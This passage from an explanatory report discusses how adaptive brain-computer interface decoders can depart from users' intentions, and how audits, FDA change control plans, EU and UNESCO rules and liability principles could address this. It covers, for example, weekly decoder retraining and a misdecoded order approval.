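If each question takes three seconds, asking every time takes 50 minutes and asking only after an error signal takes about seven. For most purposes, asking only after an error signal looks best. Asking every time prevents more mistakes, but a tired user may start confirming everything without reading it, and then the questions prevent none. Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to language models, that a plausible mistake may take several rounds of clarification to correct, and a brain-computer interface gives the user few ways to reply.

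Nagarajan lets the user or a clinician define the goals but does not settle who decides what counts as high stakes. A designer might class bank transfers as high-stakes and chat messages as low-stakes, but a message to an estranged sister may matter more to the user than a small payment. Users could mark the contacts and actions that always need confirmation, and those that never do. For a stimulator that can alter mood, the patient and clinician would need to agree in advance on what needs confirmation, because the stimulation might change how the patient judges the risk.

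### When short-term success hides a loss

The gate is meant to prevent what Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting. This occurs when assistance that adapts to the user improves a short-term measure while making a lasting goal worse:

ΔP_proximal > 0 while ΔG_durable < 0

P might be typing speed, and G might be how far users stand by what they have written. Suppose a speller learns which phrases its user accepts fastest and offers more of them. The speller meets the definition if messages go out faster but the user recognises fewer of them as their own, provided this loss comes from the assistance and not from decoding errors alone. If the speller had always offered the same bland phrases, Nagarajan would call this over-assistance.

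The definition requires someone to name the lasting goal beforehand, and that choice determines what counts as a failure. Nagarajan accepts that some users will prefer speed to fine control. They may accept a slightly less personal message in return. In rehabilitation, the patient may want the robotic arm to deliver a drink now, while the therapist wants the patient to do enough of the work to recover some movement. An arm that took over more of the reach each week could satisfy the patient while defeating the therapist's goal. As with the hidden effort penalty in the Washington experiment, this conflict would not show up in a score for completed tasks.

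### Testing what the assistance contributes

One audit that Nagarajan suggests holds the neural evidence fixed and varies the assistance. Researchers could run one recording through the decoder alone, then with automatic completion, then with completion that takes account of uncertainty. Any difference in the output must come from the assistance. The study of the neural share of speller output used a similar approach. The audit would catch a language model that turns "Call Maeve" into "Call Dave", but it would miss a mistake already in the decoder, such as one learned from training on "Dave" as the correct label. A difference also doesn't show which output the user wanted, so researchers need a known target or the user's own judgement.

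Recorded data works better for testing assistance with single choices than with steering. If the assistance moves the cursor somewhere it did not go in the recording, the rest of the recording contains the user's reactions to the wrong cursor position. A continuous task therefore needs a live test in which the software switches randomly between kinds of assistance.

The reverse test keeps the software but removes the information in the neural data. DiGiovanna and colleagues scrambled the rats' neural data and trained a new decoder on it. The decoder succeeded on 47 per cent of trials by always going to the right-hand target. That is three times the success rate of random movements, so doing better than random is weak evidence that a decoder is using the brain signal. With equal numbers of trials on each side, the scrambled decoder must have succeeded on about 94 per cent of right-hand trials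 and none of the left-hand ones. Auditors should therefore check the success rate for each goal separately. Scrambling can reveal software that makes the choices itself, but a decoder could pass this test and still follow the user's slips and passing impulses.

A withdrawal test measures what the user can still do with less assistance. Suppose someone initially completes 40 per cent of reaches unaided and 80 per cent with help. If they manage 55 per cent after the help ends, they have learned something. If they manage 25 per cent, they may have lost skill, or the recording may have deteriorated. Comparing them with people whose assistance stayed fixed would help to distinguish these causes. A return to 40 per cent is not a sign of harm, because the person may simply need the help.

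A withdrawal test is most informative in rehabilitation, where the aim is for patients to manage without the device. It can miss changes in what people want to say. A user who has grown used to the speller's bland phrases may keep writing them without it, and the test would show no difference. With a stimulator, full withdrawal could bring symptoms back, but clinicians can alternate adaptive and constant stimulation without telling the patient which is running, as Oehrn's team did.

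Designers can also log how often users override the software. Frequent overrides reveal mismatches that users notice and can act on. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean the software is right, the user is too tired to object, or the override is hard to reach. In Zhang's augmented-reality kitchen, for example, once the robot had chosen an action, users had no override that would leave the oven alone.

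Asking users to endorse messages later can catch some of what the override log misses. A user could look through yesterday's messages and mark any they would not have written, without interrupting a conversation. But people may forget what they meant, or accept a sentence because it sounds like something they might have said. A stricter version would show the software's first and second choices side by side, in random order, and ask which one the user had meant. If users often picked the second choice, the designers would have evidence of a mismatch that neither the error signals nor the override log had caught.

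## Rules for decoders that change after approval

Designers will want to change a decoder when they find a mismatch, and a decoder that retrains itself also changes on its own. Medical regulators have traditionally reviewed one version of a device and expected a new application whenever the maker altered it significantly. An implant that retrains every week could in principle require 52 applications a year for each patient.

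In December 2022, the US Congress gave makers an alternative to applying for each change separately. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. The plan is optional, as Jessica Paulsen of the FDA explained in the agency's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

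### What a maker specifies in advance

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives advice on plans for devices that use AI. Both this version and the current one, issued under the same title in August 2025, describe a plan with three parts.

| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or a person will make it, and whether it will be the same on every device |
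| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect and label data, retrain the software, test each update against criteria fixed in advance, and install it |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and how the tests keep the risks under control |

Planned changes have to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a cursor implant could not include turning the implant into a speech device. If an update fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not install the update. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and so does a planned change if the maker doesn't follow the protocol. Changes to the plan itself generally need one too.

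The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to the FDA, a company that departs from its plan generally makes its device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the device can then be seized. If a company's plan said that users would check every update, the company would have to let them.

A plan can cover learning on an individual patient's device, since the FDA allows for local changes that depend on the patient and for devices that update continuously during use. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that the August issue still covers automatic and patient-specific changes. However, the FDA promises only to consider automatic changes. It suggests that makers set firm boundaries on them and encourages makers of implants to discuss their plans with reviewers early.

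### A decoder that retrains every week

A hypothetical cursor implant retrains every Sunday night on data from the past week. Like the system Wilson and colleagues tested, it infers from the cursor's path what the user was aiming at.

1. The maker decides whether the retraining belongs in a plan. Plans are for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, such as those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. New decoder weights could make the cursor unusable, so these probably qualify.
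2. In the description, the maker explains that software will replace the weights once a week, separately for each patient, because neural signals drift. It also sets limits, such as a maximum cursor speed and a fixed list of commands.
3. In the protocol, the maker explains what the retraining optimises, how the software infers targets and which recordings it keeps aside for testing.
4. On Sunday night, the software trains a new decoder and tests it. If the new decoder fails, the old one stays.
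5. If it passes, the software installs it, tells the user and records the version. The maker watches for problems across all its patients.

The test in step 4 is the weak point, because it can favour the wrong decoder if its correct answers are also inferred targets. In the earlier example of mislabelled upward aims, the decoder that veered to the right fitted the labels better than one that did exactly what the user wanted, so it would score higher on this test every Sunday.

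The FDA wants to know whether the correct answers a maker tests against come from the best available process. For a cursor, a better process is to have the user steer to targets on the screen, but a quick check of this kind isn't very informative. Suppose the new decoder reaches 90 per cent of targets when the old one reached 95. If the pass mark is 18 targets out of 20, the worse decoder will pass about two times in three. With 100 targets and a pass mark of 93, it will pass only about one time in five. But at three seconds a target, the longer check takes five minutes, and a decoder as good as the old one would fail it about one time in eight.

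The maker also has to choose what to compare each update with. If each weekly update is allowed to be 2 per cent worse than the last, a decoder could lose 65 per cent of its performance in a year while passing every test (0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35). The FDA therefore recommends comparing each update with the original version as well. But after months of drift, the original decoder may be nearly useless on new recordings, so almost any update would beat it. A safer rule would require each update to come close to the score the original decoder achieved when it was new.

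The FDA's advice on test data fits this implant less well. The agency recommends that the data generally come from several sites that didn't supply the training data, which makes sense for software that reads scans. A decoder for one person's brain, however, has to work only for that person. The maker can test the retraining method on many patients before approval, but each weekly decoder needs a test with its own user.

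| Change to the cursor implant | Does it need a new submission? |
|---|---|
| New weights that pass the planned test | No |
| New weights that pass only because the maker lowered the pass mark | Probably |
| A switch to inferred targets, when the plan describes only targets on the screen | Probably |
| A heavier penalty on large weights, which makes the user work harder | Depends on how precisely the plan describes the retraining |
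| Decoding speech as well as cursor movement | Yes |
| A new colour for the cursor | Probably not, but the maker documents it |

The fourth row matters because a tracking test might not detect a heavier penalty, as in the Washington experiment. The FDA asks makers to state the objective of retraining, so a reviewer could question the penalty. But users may never learn of the penalty, because the public summary of a plan can leave out trade secrets.

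### What trials have to measure

The FDA's guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation dates from May 2021, and the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* still lists it. It too is advice, and it recommends that companies record every adverse event, follow participants for at least a year and study the device in realistic home use. It leaves each company to choose a measure of effectiveness and justify it, including how large a difference would matter to patients. The section on endpoints, the results used to judge a device in a trial, doesn't mention agency, authorship or agreement with the user's intention.

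A company could still propose such an endpoint. The FDA accepts patients' own reports where the patient is the best judge of the outcome, and the user is surely the best judge of whether a sentence was the one they meant. For a main trial, the company would normally have to validate the questionnaire first. An early feasibility study could help with that, because the FDA doesn't require such studies to use validated endpoints.

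The guidance also suggests enrolling people who can communicate verbally or by typing. This is reasonable because such participants can consent and report what they were trying to do. But it may exclude people who cannot communicate at all, who have the most to gain from a speech implant and the least chance of correcting it. Companies can propose other criteria if they justify them.

The choice of endpoint matters because companies will tune their decoders to it. Suppose a company tests a speech decoder on 1,000 sentences, 20 of which contain an unusual name. With a low weight on the language model, the decoder gets 98 of the 980 ordinary sentences wrong and 2 of the 20 with unusual names. With a higher weight, it gets 70 and 18 wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 90 to 91.2 per cent, so the change looks like an improvement, but the error rate for sentences with unusual names rises from 10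 to 90 per cent.

The FDA's advice on change plans partly answers this. In it, the agency repeatedly asks companies to consider groups of patients separately, by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. Companies could likewise report separate results for different kinds of message, such as names, refusals and jokes.

Measures of function and quality of life come closer than accuracy to what users want. But many patients in the trial of the approved adaptive stimulator preferred the mode that gave them fewer hours of good symptom control. Even safety results are hard to compare. Tu (2026) finds that the evidence on implanted interfaces is fragmented, with small and sometimes overlapping groups of participants. Tu proposes a small common set of data for all trials, with input from participants and caregivers. Adding a question about whether the device did what the participant meant would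 take little extra work. Tu already treats the loss of functions that participants depend on as part of the safety record.

### Europe and UNESCO

In the European Union, an implanted decoder already needs certification under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent certifier, known as a notified body, must approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that negotiators kept medical devices with AI in that category.

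One of these duties is human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. This requirement suits a radiologist checking software's reading of a scan. With a speech implant, the most obvious overseer is the user, who may have to override the decoder through the decoder itself. A patient with an adaptive stimulator may not notice when to pause it. For oversight to work, designers would need to provide a separate control, such as an eye tracker, and enough time to use it.

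Article 15 applies more directly to self-training because it requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as happens when a decoder trains on "Call Dave" after the user tried to say "Call Maeve". The Act also has a counterpart to the US plan. Changes that the maker specifies at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

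None of these AI Act duties applies to implants yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The European Parliament notes that the amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", so a company might argue that a language model that only tidies up sentences falls outside it. The European Commission has separately proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, so the duties could change again before 2028.

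In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which UNESCO calls the first global standard-setting instrument in the field. *Mind over machine* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that the Recommendation's principles include freedom of thought, meaning that people keep control over their mind and body. That is closer to the user's intentions than any measure of word accuracy. Smedley (2025) writes that the Recommendation "entered into force" on 12 November, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that it is not legally binding, although it also addresses companies and research organisations.

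| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US law on change plans, section 515C | Binding |
| FDA guidance on change plans and on implanted interfaces | Advice |
| A maker's own authorised change plan | Binding on that maker |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding |
| EU AI Act duties for AI in medical devices | Due to apply from 2 August 2028 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Advice to governments, companies and researchers |

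### Who answers for a decoded message

Suppose a woman who runs a small business speaks through an implant that voices each sentence as soon as she finishes it. The implant's decoder retrains overnight, and the next day a supplier asks her to approve an order for £20,000. She tries to say "I can't approve that", but the implant says "I can approve that", and the supplier ships the goods.

In *Doing Things with Thoughts* (2019), Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues asked whether causing something through a brain-computer interface, without moving the body, counts as an action. In *When Thinking Is Doing* (2020), Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argued that the law should generally treat it as one, and should broaden any definition of action that requires a willed bodily movement. They also noted that users may be less able to control or foresee the results than those of ordinary actions.

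On this view the woman acted, because she tried to speak and speech came out. But she did not approve the order, any more than she would have if an interpreter had mistranslated her. Whether she shares the blame depends partly on what she could have foreseen. If the decoder reverses the meaning of one sentence in 2,000 and she speaks 250 sentences a day, she can expect a reversal about every eight days. She might reasonably switch on confirmation before discussing large orders. Expecting her to confirm everything she says would be unreasonable, because she could then no longer speak at the speed of ordinary conversation.

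The maker's share of the responsibility depends on the update. If the maker skipped the planned test, it broke its own plan. If it ran the test but counted all wrong words equally, "can" for "can't" would have counted the same as "a" for "the", and the decoder might have passed with fewer errors overall but more reversed meanings. The maker would have followed its plan but could still be criticized for the criterion it chose. The clinic would bear some responsibility if a technician had turned confirmation off without telling her. The supplier could have asked for the order in writing.

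Everyone may also have behaved reasonably, and the error may have been one of the few that a good decoder makes. In *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2019), Bublitz and colleagues examined whether such devices create responsibility gaps. Even if no one is to blame, the woman need not bear the loss, because the law can decide who pays without finding anyone at fault. Makers could insure against such errors and spread the cost over all their customers. But if they had to pay for every misdecoded word, they might force users to confirm every sentence.

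Investigators would need the recording, the version of the decoder in use that day, its other candidate sentences and what the woman saw on her screen to settle any of this. That version may no longer exist after the next Sunday's update unless the maker has kept it. Her own account would help, but users blamed themselves in the interviews by Kögel and colleagues, so she might apologise for a mistake the decoder made. The records would also contain brain activity from private conversations, so she should have a say in who can open them.

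### Users as designers

Users could influence these choices earlier, when designers decide what counts as an error. Paschall, Beck and colleagues argue in *Volitional BCI* that brain-computer interfaces are not currently optimised for agency and that users should be equal partners in designing them. They want designers to settle who decides whether the interface is running, and whether the user can tell when it is. They contrast interfaces that need repeated permission with ones that run until the user declines. The business owner might want the first kind for orders and the second for chatting with friends.

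They also consider software that infers from brain activity whether the user is willing to be decoded, instead of asking. This would save effort, but the software could misread willingness just as it misreads words, and a user might then be unable to refuse. An ordinary switch would be more reliable if the user can operate one.

The FDA encourages companies to involve patients in designing trials and suggests studying which risks and burdens they would accept. Patients could decide, for instance, whether a more reliable weekly check is worth five minutes of their time. But few people have these implants, and the first volunteers may want different things from later users. Someone who runs meetings may care most about speed and exact wording, while someone who mainly needs to call a nurse may care most about never being ignored. People also find it hard to judge an objective before they have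 lived with it, and by then the company may need a new submission to change it.

The more settings users can choose, the more combinations a company has to test. Two settings with three levels each give nine combinations, but five settings with four levels each give 1,024, far more than a company could try with a handful of participants. A company could start with the weight given to the language model, test several values and have the whole range authorised with the device. If the language model kept replacing the name of a user's friend, Maeve, with a more common word, the user could then lower the weight the same day, without waiting for the maker or the FDA.
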